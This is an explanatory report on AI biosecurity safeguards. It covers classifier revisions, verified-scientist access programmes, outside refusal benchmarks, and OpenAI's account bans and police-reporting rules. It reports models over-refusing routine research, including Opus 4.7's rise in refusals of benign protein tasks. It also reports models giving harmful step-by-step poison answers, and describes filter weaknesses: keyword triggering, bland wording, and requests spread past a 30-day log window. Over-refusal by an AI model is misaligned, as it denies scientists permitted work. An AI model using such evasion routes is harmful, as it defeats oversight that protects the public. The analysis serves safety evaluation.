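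Anthropic has described its main result in two ways. In August, it said the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure seems to cover all biology-related fallbacks, including those on research questions the filter is meant to catch, which the September figure excludes.

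Readers can learn little about scientists from either version, as an invented example shows. Suppose users ask 1,000 biology questions, 900 everyday and 100 from professional research, and the launch filter sends them all to the weaker model.

| Questions | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks after revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900 | 50 | −94% |
| Professional research | 100 | 100 | 0% |
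| All | 1,000 | 150 | −85% |

If the 85% reduction applies only to everyday questions, 135 of those still fall back and total fallbacks drop by about 77%. On either reading, the researchers notice no improvement.

The figure also leaves out misses, the harmful requests that the filter fails to block. Retraining can in principle reduce both misses and false alarms, but the old filter blocked almost all biology, so it already missed very little apart from jailbreaks and disguised requests. The revised filter therefore probably misses more, and the size of that increase is what matters.

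Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That could be true even if it misses far more harmful requests than the old one. If the old classifier missed 5 of every 1,000 harmful requests and the new one missed 20, misses would quadruple, but the new one would still catch 98%. Anthropic could show whether misses have increased by running both versions on the same harmful and dual-use requests and publishing the two miss rates. It might worry about encouraging attackers, but it has published catch rates for earlier classifiers.

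Most of the new misses are probably requests that resemble the uses Anthropic has just allowed. Such elementary help is more useful to novices than to trained scientists, whose research-level questions the filter still blocks. The revision therefore gives up a little protection against novices and keeps most of the protection against experts, which is sensible if Anthropic is right about where Fable 5 helps most.

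### Two programmes for verified scientists

A better classifier can't help a virologist much, because the virologist's questions are dual use. Verified access lowers *p* in the formula, the chance that a request is harmful, for the same wording. Suppose again that the filter should block anything above a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. A virology question from an unknown user might have a 1 in 20,000 chance, so the filter blocks it. If vetting makes a user ten times less likely to mean harm, the same question has a 1 in 200,000 chance and the system can answer it.

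Anthropic's scheme is the Life Sciences Verification Program. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether. By September it was more cautious, and described Mythos 5.1 as having safeguards designed for professional research and development, with all its other safeguards still in place. The programme also covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so verification can help biologists who don't need the most powerful model.

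Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, months after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The first participants had enrolled by late August. Anthropic doesn't explain the government's role in its September announcement, such as whether it advises on the rules, checks applicants or has a say over who gets in.

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program admits select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, according to an undated help page of the same name. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

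| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Vetted life scientists and organisations; Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first | Select institutions with a service agreement |
| How to apply | Through the verification programme | Through an OpenAI account representative |
| What is looser | Biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Detail of answers in dual-use areas |
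| What stays blocked | Whatever the professional safeguards and the other filters cover | Answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks |
| What the company records | Mythos traffic, for 30 days by default | Close monitoring for abuse, with no retention period given |
| Government role | Partnership with the US government | None mentioned |

Records matter here because the filter is looser. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June, it said the data would help it detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A month of records is enough to show a burst of alarming questions, but a biology project can last a year, and someone who spreads the sensitive steps over that year might never have two of them on record at once.

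Companies with secret drug candidates dislike having their questions stored. To address this, Anthropic is planning Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data on the customer's own cloud while still monitoring it automatically. Until the system is available, Anthropic lets some verified cybersecurity customers keep their existing agreements that Anthropic won't store their data, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists.

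### Who gets left out and who gets in

OpenAI's conditions favour large institutions. A university or drug company may have a service agreement, an account representative and a biosafety office that can fill in the forms, but a four-person start-up may have none of these, even if its science is excellent and harmless. Anthropic's programme looks more open because Anthropic refers to vetted individuals as well as organisations, but an unknown laboratory still takes longer to vet than a famous one.

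Laboratories outside the United States face a further obstacle. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 designed strong binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, for a protein of the Nipah virus. Nipah kills a large share of the people it infects, and most outbreaks happen in South and South-East Asia, so a laboratory in Bangladesh has more reason than most to want this kind of help.

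Anthropic doesn't fully control how quickly it can extend access abroad. It suspended access to Mythos 5 over the summer, then restored it for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model and approved the move. A foreign scientist could therefore pass every check and still lose access because of a US government decision. The argument for starting in the US is that an American company can more easily check an American employer, and both are subject to US law. That is a better reason to expand slowly abroad than to limit access to the US permanently.

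Insiders are a harder problem, because verification selects people with the training and equipment to do harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. Ivins had decades of experience, a secure laboratory and a government employer, so on paper he would have been an ideal candidate for verified access.

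In the invented example above, vetting lowered the chance of harm from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, which was below the threshold of 1 in 100,000. But if a trained person with a laboratory could do five times as much damage as an average user, the threshold would drop to 1 in 500,000, and the filter should block the question. Blocking a scientist who is working on a vaccine also loses more than blocking a curious teenager, and if the loss is five times as large, the threshold returns to 1 in 100,000. The case for verified access therefore depends on whether vetting lowers the odds of misuse by more than expertise increases the possible damage, after counting the value of the research, and nobody has measured any of the three.

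An institution's reputation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes the organisation on average, while the request comes from one person, perhaps a visiting student or someone using a stolen password. Reputation helps most when the institution supervises its own people, which may be why OpenAI considers security controls as well as the applicant's identity.

Supervision by an institution fails if the institution itself is developing weapons. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic leaves any human review to the customer by default. A drug company's safety officer knows its projects and can tell an unusual question from a routine one better than a reviewer at Anthropic could. But in an organisation like Biopreparat, which hid its purpose even from most of its own researchers, the reviewers would work for the people running the weapons programme. Anthropic would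 then have to rely on the automated monitoring and on its original decision to admit the customer.

Approving projects instead of people would ease some of these problems. A reviewer who has read a proposal for work on one disease can loosen the filter for that work and leave it in place elsewhere, so an unrelated question about a dangerous virus would stand out. Anthropic's possible exemptions for its rare disease grants come close to this, as does OpenAI's interest in the intended use. Project approval would also be fairer to small laboratories, because a little-known laboratory can still write a good proposal. The drawback is the extra work, since research often changes direction and scientists would have to seek approval again each time.

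Anthropic has cited its own investigations of biology research on its platform to support verified access, but the argument for verified access doesn't depend on those investigations. As long as honest and dishonest virologists ask the same questions, a provider has to refuse everyone, answer everyone, or learn something about who is asking.

### How dangerous is the model behind the filter?

Verified scientists get abilities that the filter withholds from everyone else, so the programme's risk depends on how dangerous those abilities are. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its next tier, CB-2, is for models that could replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and use a new weapon of either kind.

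Anthropic evaluated whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 tier using expert red teaming, automated tests, and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. It found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still below CB-2, and released it with the same safeguards as before.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had based this conclusion on thin evidence. The decision rested mostly on the judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a third of qualified chemists would have rated the model's help as good enough to reach CB-2, a panel of three would include none of them about 30% of the time.

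The reviewers also doubted that one of the automated tests, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, brought out the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. At Anthropic's prices, a million tokens cost no more than $50, while the reviewers put a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. Equal spending isn't necessarily the right standard, since a model can work much faster than a person. But CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which would spend more than $50, so a low score on a small budget is weak evidence that the model is safe in their hands.

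Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for this tier since May, although it had released several stronger models. It also reported no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, though it gave outside testers an early version to study other dangers, such as the model acting autonomously. The reviewers suggested letting an independent assessor see the unpublished data, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. That seems a modest request for such an important decision. Expert panels and long exercises take time, and they will be harder to fit in as new models arrive every few months.

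An error in this judgement would matter most inside the verification programme, because vetted users have a looser filter, designed on the assumption that the model can't yet replace an expert. A broad filter still restricts ordinary users' access to Fable 5.1's research abilities.

### Fable 5.2 and the pause on general release

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are again one model with two levels of safeguards, and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme. In September, enrolment beyond the first participants was still only planned.

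On a general test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The test covers much more than sensitive biology, so its average can hide a larger effect on that work, as the session figures from June can. For protein design, Anthropic lists 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable 5.2, which suggests that molecular design is still largely closed to ordinary users.

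On November 30, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Facing a similar choice in June, the company had released Fable 5 with a crude filter because a precise one would have taken weeks or months longer. The misuse filters cover cyberattacks as well as biology, and the pause applies only to general release. Anthropic could still give its next model to vetted organisations first, in which case the biologists it shut out of Fable 5 in June might be among the first to use it.

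## Outside tests of what assistants refuse and what they answer

Providers usually choose the questions, run the tests and decide what to publish when they report their own false-positive figures. Anthropic did so when it reported that its August revision had cut biology fallbacks. In July 2026, two groups outside the large AI companies published tests that gave the same items to several providers' models. Both groups counted how often a model refused harmless work and how often it helped with harmful work.

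### Who wrote the items

The larger test comes from SecureBio. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 questions that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Each question needed consensus approval over three rounds of review.

The team sorted the questions by risk. The most dangerous set has 249 questions on the narrow band of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the researchers want models to refuse to answer them for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should refuse to discuss with the public but answer for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. Sixty of the harmless questions, such as those on the diplomatic history of bioweapons or how vaccines work, are deliberately close to dangerous topics.

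SecureBio put each question ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, with no tools and no follow-up. A block reported by the provider's system counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models voted on whether the response contained what the question asked for, so an answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer. Several AI firms helped fund the work, though Marshall and colleagues say no funder took part in writing the questions or analysing the results.

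LatchBio, a San Francisco company that sells software to biologists, built the other test with American Wetware of Boston. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks by 14 experts. The 61 "routine" tasks come from published research. The 46 "red-team" tasks are fictional projects that look like research but contain a hazard that becomes clear only when someone analyses the attached data. The experts also labelled each task with a biosafety level from 1 to 4, which indicates the precautions a laboratory needs.

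Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI ran as agents that could open files and use programs. Each ran in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. Some models ran in two harnesses, which made 16 combinations of model and harness. Each combination tried every task three times.

| Test and model | Harmless items refused | Harmful items not refused |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 3.6% |
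| BioTIER: Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 4.5% |
| BioTIER: Grok 4.20, May | 2–5% | 19.8% |
| BioTIER: GPT-5.5, May | about 2% or less | 32.8% |
| BioTIER: Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | about 2% or less | 54.5% |
| BioTIER: DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 2% or less | 94.4% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal: lowest and highest of 16 combinations | 7–74% | 38–99% |

GPT-5.5 seems to refuse almost none of the harmless questions on BioTIER. In one of its BioSecBench-Refusal runs, though, OpenAI's filter blocked about 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. Both results can be right, because the two tests use different definitions of harmless. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly ones a student or a curious reader might ask. BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks are working research, often on pathogens or toxins, and some would probably fall into BioTIER's middle set, where refusing a member of the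 public counts as correct.

This also explains why the two groups describe over-refusal so differently. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls it "a minority failure mode" for now, which fits what a student would see. A virologist's experience would be closer to that of Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses these models for bioengineering. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes him as saying "my daily experience is one of frustration".

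BioTIER also found a weakness that most of the 52 models share. They answered every question on one topic, which the researchers do not name. That topic accounted for 42–45% of the harmful questions that the four strictest models answered.

One strict provider can do little about what other providers' models answer. The most permissive model answered 95% of the questions that call for refusal, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5%. In July, every open-weight model in the test refused fewer than half of these questions. In November, the AI company Reflection reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is an average over several categories of harm, so it can't be compared with the BioTIER scores.

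### Why one score is not enough

A program that refused everything would score 73% on BioTIER, because 398 of the 542 questions call for refusal. On BioSecBench-Refusal it would score 43%, and a program that answered everything would score 57%. The program that refused everything would look perfectly safe if a provider reported only the harmful items, and the one that answered everything would look perfectly useful if the provider reported only the harmless ones.

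Overall accuracy can be just as misleading for models that do read the question. Suppose two models each face 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions:

- Model A refuses 95 of the harmful questions and 45 of the harmless ones, so it handles 95 + 55 = 150 correctly.
- Model B refuses 55 of the harmful questions and 5 of the harmless ones, so it handles 55 + 95 = 150 correctly.

Both models are 75% accurate. Researchers sometimes use Youden's *J* instead, which is the share of harmful items refused minus the share of harmless items refused. The two models also have the same *J*, since 0.95 − 0.45 and 0.55 − 0.05 both equal 0.50.

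If 100 of a million questions were harmful, Model A would answer 5 of those and refuse about 450,000 harmless ones, while Model B would answer 45 and refuse about 50,000. A provider whose model could give real help with a weapon might choose A for the public and B for scientists whose identity it has checked. The provider couldn't make that choice from the accuracy or from *J*.

*RefusalBench*, a live results table from Applied Scientific Intelligence, lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

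A provider can sometimes get a model to refuse more harmful questions without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's harmful questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. This is good evidence about usefulness to students and the general public, but much weaker evidence about usefulness to researchers, because BioTIER counts refusing a dual-use research question as a success.

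### Risk or alarming words

Wintermute and colleagues found that assistants refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks in nearly every combination tested. The routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while experts had written the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The researchers think that today's filters react largely to such words. A filter that worked this way would stop a vaccine researcher who named a pathogen and let through a weapons project described in bland terms.

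They also report that the two refusal rates rise and fall together across the 16 combinations, with a correlation of 0.91, and infer that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because providers differ in how strict they are, and a strict one will refuse more of everything even if it judges each request on its merits. The higher refusal rate for legitimate work is stronger evidence. However, the experts designed the tasks so that a filter that relies only on surface text would fail, so the result shows that such failures happen but not how common they are among real requests.

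*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the live table, provides the best evidence on the other side. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. Across the three versions, refusals rose from 3% to 54% to 82% for Grok 4.20, and from 33% to 92% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of the tasks in each version, so its high refusal rate had little to do with how dangerous the target was.

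However, changing the target also changes its name, so a filter that only checked for a list of alarming names would produce the same rise as one that assessed the danger.

Comparing different tasks on similar targets partly avoids this problem. Anthropic's four models refused every protein-design and protocol task on the middle group of pathogens, but only 35% of tasks asking for data-analysis code about pathogens in that group. For human proteins, where the requests named no pathogen, they refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. A list of pathogen names can't explain either difference, so the safeguards must also respond to the requested task. They might still be responding to words like "design", and Weidener and colleagues say they can't rule out a keyword explanation. Settling the question would take an experiment that varied the wording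 and the risk separately.

The comparison of Claude versions shows that a provider can refuse more requests without blocking more dangerous ones. Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the tasks on human proteins, up from 33% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused all the tasks on the most dangerous targets, so the extra refusals on this benchmark fell almost entirely on benign work, and *J* dropped from 0.67 to 0.23.

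Some models recognise a hazard even when a request contains no obvious warning words. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology agents, includes a task with a deliberately hidden harmful purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Refusals were rare on a task about programming a laboratory robot. This compares only one task of each kind, but the pattern is consistent with a safeguard that responds to risk.

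LatchBio later found something similar on its own benchmark. A newer version of Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, though that is a low bar for a safeguard against biological weapons. Nearly all of the model's refusals came from its own reasoning rather than a filter. It tended to help with tasks that aimed to neutralise a toxin and refuse those that aimed to redesign one, which it couldn't have done by reacting only to the word "toxin".

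These results suggest that the answer differs between the filter and the model. A filter has to decide quickly and may check little beyond the text of the request, while an agent can open the attached data and work out what it contains. In most of the combinations that Wintermute and colleagues tested, the filter caused more refusals than the model did, so it often ended the task before the model could examine anything. When they asked the agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small, and it was measured on few runs because the filters had blocked so many.

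### Open classifiers on their own

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six openly available input classifiers, which check a request before any model answers it. The company used 33 of its concerning tasks and 40 of its routine ones, and put the attached data directly into the text.

Llama Guard 4 caught the most, flagging 76% of the concerning tasks, but it also flagged 55% of the routine ones. Nemotron flagged 9% of the concerning tasks and 12% of the routine ones, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 24% and 28%. Shieldstral lets its user choose the cut-off, and at the strictest setting it flagged 24% of the concerning tasks and more than half of the routine ones. A classifier that flagged tasks at random would flag the same share of each kind, so only Llama Guard 4 of these four classifiers did better than chance on these tasks.

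The samples are small, and with 33 concerning tasks, a catch rate of 76% is consistent with a true rate from about 59% to 87%. Most of the classifiers cover harmful content in general, and their developers hadn't trained them to analyse biological data.

The errors on routine tasks support the view that keywords trigger the flags. The five most-flagged tasks were all basic or defensive research, but each mentioned a recognisable disease or pathogen. One mentioned multiple sclerosis, which isn't infectious.

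As LatchBio notes, these rates describe only the input classifier, and the rest of a provider's system could still stop a request that the classifier let through. LatchBio has a commercial interest in filters that don't block its customers, and it chose which of its tasks to include. These are reasons for someone else to repeat the test, especially on the routine tasks, where opinions differ most about what a filter should allow.

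### Disagreement, ageing and hidden layers

Experts disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Designing a protein that binds to a toxin can be a step towards an antivenom. Wintermute and colleagues count such a task as routine because scientists have published similar work. Weidener and colleagues put toxin targets in their highest risk group, where their scoring treats a refusal as correct. A model that refuses the task could therefore lose marks on the first benchmark and gain them on the second.

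Wintermute and colleagues accept that a refusal test in biosecurity has "no single correct answer". They say an assistant that refuses a routine task is being stricter than the journals that published the research. That comparison is fair for a scientist with a laboratory and a safety committee, but less persuasive for an anonymous user whose project no committee has reviewed.

Both the questions and the scores become outdated, because new research changes which knowledge is dangerous and developers who obtain the questions could train their models to pass. SecureBio withholds some questions to detect such training. Both groups restrict access to the full sets, which protects the tests but leaves most readers unable to judge the experts' labels.

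The models can change within weeks. SecureBio retested four of them on July 2, only weeks after the first run, and found that three had changed their refusal rates on harmful questions by 12 to 28 percentage points under unchanged names. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67% to 52%, and only Claude Opus 4.8 held steady. LatchBio likewise found that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done much worse. Scores are therefore of little use without a test date. Neither group's July results cover Claude Fable 5, whose broad biology filter would probably have led it to answer very few harmful questions and refuse a great many harmless ones.

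A weapons project would also take weeks or months, with laboratory results shaping each new question. BioTIER uses single questions in English, without jailbreaks. LatchBio's agents work through longer tasks, but each task is separate. Neither test can measure whether a provider would notice a suspicious pattern in an account over a month, or whether a patient user could get past a refusal. BioTIER's scoring may also overstate the danger of a miss, because it counts an answer as substantive even if it is wrong, so an old, permissive model that gets the science wrong scores as badly as one that gives expert help.

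Outsiders can often tell whether a refusal came from the provider's system or from the model, but not which part of the system caused it. The user sees much the same message whether the block came from a check on the request, a check on the answer or a probe inside the model. When most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals became system-level blocks between May and July, SecureBio could see the change but not what Google had altered. Providers can help by turning filters off for testers. OpenAI switched off its biology filter for a week in April 2026 so that SecureBio could test what GPT-5.5 knew. Running a refusal test with the filter off and then on would show how much of the screening the filter does.

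## ChatGPT accounts banned over poison and bioweapon questions

Refusal tests check only whether an assistant answers or declines, but OpenAI can also investigate the ChatGPT user who asked, close the account and call the police. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had closed the accounts of people who asked about poisons and biological weapons. Some of them had already received accurate answers, and OpenAI hadn't reported any of them to the authorities.

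### The system OpenAI described in June 2025

OpenAI had published its plan for such cases a year earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The company expected its next models to reach "High" capability in biology, which in its risk framework means they could meaningfully help people with basic training create a biological or chemical threat.

The plan began with training the model to refuse explicit requests for weapons help. On dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the model was to explain the science in general terms but leave out the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls this method "safe-completions" and says the training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user means well. This suits dual-use subjects because the model doesn't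 have to guess the user's purpose, but if it misjudges how much detail is safe, it gives too much to everyone who asks.

Monitors ran on every product that used a frontier model. When a filter flagged an answer as unsafe, the system blocked it and started an automated review, and a person read the conversation if necessary. OpenAI could then suspend the account and investigate the user further. It could also notify the police "in egregious cases", a term it didn't define.

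OpenAI also hired people to attack the whole system. For the most sophisticated tests, it paired expert red teamers with biologists, because most red teamers can't tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous and most biologists don't know how to break a model's safeguards.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough for screening, and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". Suppose 500 people each ask 40 weapons questions, for a total of 20,000. A system that blocks 99% of them would answer 200. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 blocked 99.7% of disguised biology questions in the company's own test, and at that rate 60 would be answered. A system that misses one in 100,000 would most likely answer none. Heidecke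 expected human monitoring and enforcement to catch whatever the automated systems missed, quickly enough to prevent harm.

### What changed by GPT-6 Astra

The safeguards OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 follow the same plan but have more parts. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on a sensitive field. If it does, a second, reasoning model identifies what kind of threat, if any, an answer might pose and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, OpenAI also reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic does with its probe. An alarm pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful, so a false alarm only delays the answer briefly.

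OpenAI also has more options for handling a suspicious account. It trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that covers more dual-use questions, and can switch a high-risk user to it. It can monitor the account more closely, restrict its access to advanced biology, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the user. OpenAI also refers some users to the police, although that isn't on this list. Businesses that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

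OpenAI tested how three of its models handled biology requests without the monitors. Converted into error rates, its scores look like this:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests not handled safely | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use requests not handled safely | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The prompts included red-teaming and synthetic examples, so these aren't failure rates in everyday use. Astra made far fewer dangerous mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused slightly more harmless requests. SecureBio found the same pattern on its BioTIER questions with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the questions that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Policy may explain part of the remaining 17.1%, because OpenAI deliberately allows answers to some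 dual-use research questions that SecureBio wants refused.

OpenAI doesn't expect to stop every answer. It worries less about a single response slipping past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, similarly argues in *Risky Business* that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which gives a provider time to notice and step in.

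That argument is sensible for biological weapons but much weaker for poisons. Someone who wants to harm one person doesn't need months of research, so a provider may never see a pattern build up. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions in its investigation were about poisons.

### What The Wall Street Journal reported

The Journal published its investigation on July 25, 2026. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. They said hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step answers that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism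 later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It also said it refers users to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real.

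Nobody has published why the users asked these questions. Some may have planned to hurt someone, while others may have been novelists, curious teenagers or people testing what ChatGPT would say. Someone who asks about poison may also be thinking of suicide, and that person needs help more than a police investigation. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in the autumn of 2025, so the hundreds of users in the report are roughly one in a million.

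That figure includes only the people OpenAI knows about. It could have missed a few dozen others if it detects nine in ten such users, or thousands if it detects one in ten. The company could roughly estimate this number by having people read a random sample of the conversations about toxins and pathogens that its monitors did not flag, though this would mean reading the private chats of many innocent users.

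In at least some of the cases, accurate step-by-step answers reached users. The model should have left out the detailed steps, and the monitor should have blocked any answer that included them. It isn't known how often both failed, or which model was responsible. OpenAI had announced the High rating for GPT-5's reasoning model, but a faster model answered most questions.

The bans stopped the users from asking more questions through those accounts, but the users still had what they had learned. Under Heidecke's standard, human enforcement was supposed to prevent the harm that an answer that screening missed might cause. A ban alone would not have stopped a user who already had the answer and meant to use it.

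### The risk rating and the pressure to say yes

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal also reported that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and that employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

There could be a good reason for this. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that it had chosen the High rating as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company should be able to lower a precautionary rating when better evidence arrives. The Active Site trial found no significant uplift on its main outcome, which gave some support for a lower rating, though the trial used OpenAI's o3 and not GPT-5.

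But the problematic answers were a reason for caution, whatever the rating. The rating measures what a model can do, and the answers suggest that its safeguards weren't reliably restricting that ability. A High rating activates OpenAI's strongest biological safeguards, so it matters a great deal whether the company relaxed any of them after lowering the rating. The published accounts of the investigation don't make this clear.

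The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, well below the experts' 80%, but it refused many of the questions. If each refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%. The model's real ability is somewhere between those two scores, and so is the threshold. OpenAI again chose caution and rated Astra High.

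Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals would block health researchers. That concern is legitimate, and scientists have complained about such refusals. But refusals annoy customers every day, while a harmful answer may have no visible consequences for years, so a company under commercial pressure will tend to notice the refusals first. OpenAI's own scores show a possible example of this trade-off between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: refusals of harmless biology requests fell by seven percentage points, while unsafe handling of severe requests rose by one and a half. The scores don't establish the cause, and both models were released well after the reported instructions. Astra then handled severe requests much more safely, while its refusals of harmless ones rose by only about one point, so the earlier models hadn't reached the limit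 of what training could achieve.

### Whether a book would do as well

Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. He points to a New York Times report that members of the militant group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and later used them in an attack. He suggests that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them just as much.

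Experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, caution that chatbots alone don't make complex biological weapons easy to produce, because people still need specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated hands-on practice. This applies less to poisons, some of which don't require a laboratory or years of training.

The reviewers judged whether the answers were accurate, so their verdict doesn't settle the argument. An accurate answer adds little danger if anyone could find the same information in a library in an afternoon. It adds more if it saves a beginner months of reading or, unlike a book, corrects a mistake the beginner has made. To tell how much danger these answers added, experts would have to compare the flagged conversations with what a similar person could find without AI in the same time. OpenAI has the conversations and could commission this comparison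 without publishing them.

Pearl expects the comparison with books to become less reassuring. He thinks uncensored versions of the most alarming frontier models of 2026 could be available in perhaps two years to people who can pay and know where to look.

For now, a company that runs a chatbot can see what users ask, which is one advantage a chatbot has over a book. OpenAI might know that a user has become fixated on poisoning a relative, which a library couldn't know about a reader, so people ask why the company didn't tell anyone.

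### When to tell the police

OpenAI's rule at the time came under scrutiny because of a shooting in February 2026 that left eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the American law firm Edelson, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it and banned the account. OpenAI's policy for contacting police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to a Canadian minister after the shooting, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account.

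After the ban, the attacker still had access to ChatGPT through a second account, which was discovered later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI has since promised to tell the police about credible threats even when the user names no target or time.

This is an improvement for chemical and biological threats, because credibility is a better test for them than imminence. Someone who needs months to prepare isn't an imminent danger for most of that time, and may no longer need the assistant once they are. A stated wish to hurt a particular person, or signs that the user has started to gather materials, would make a threat more credible than any number of questions about how toxins work. Reviewers can look for these signs without guessing when an attack might happen.

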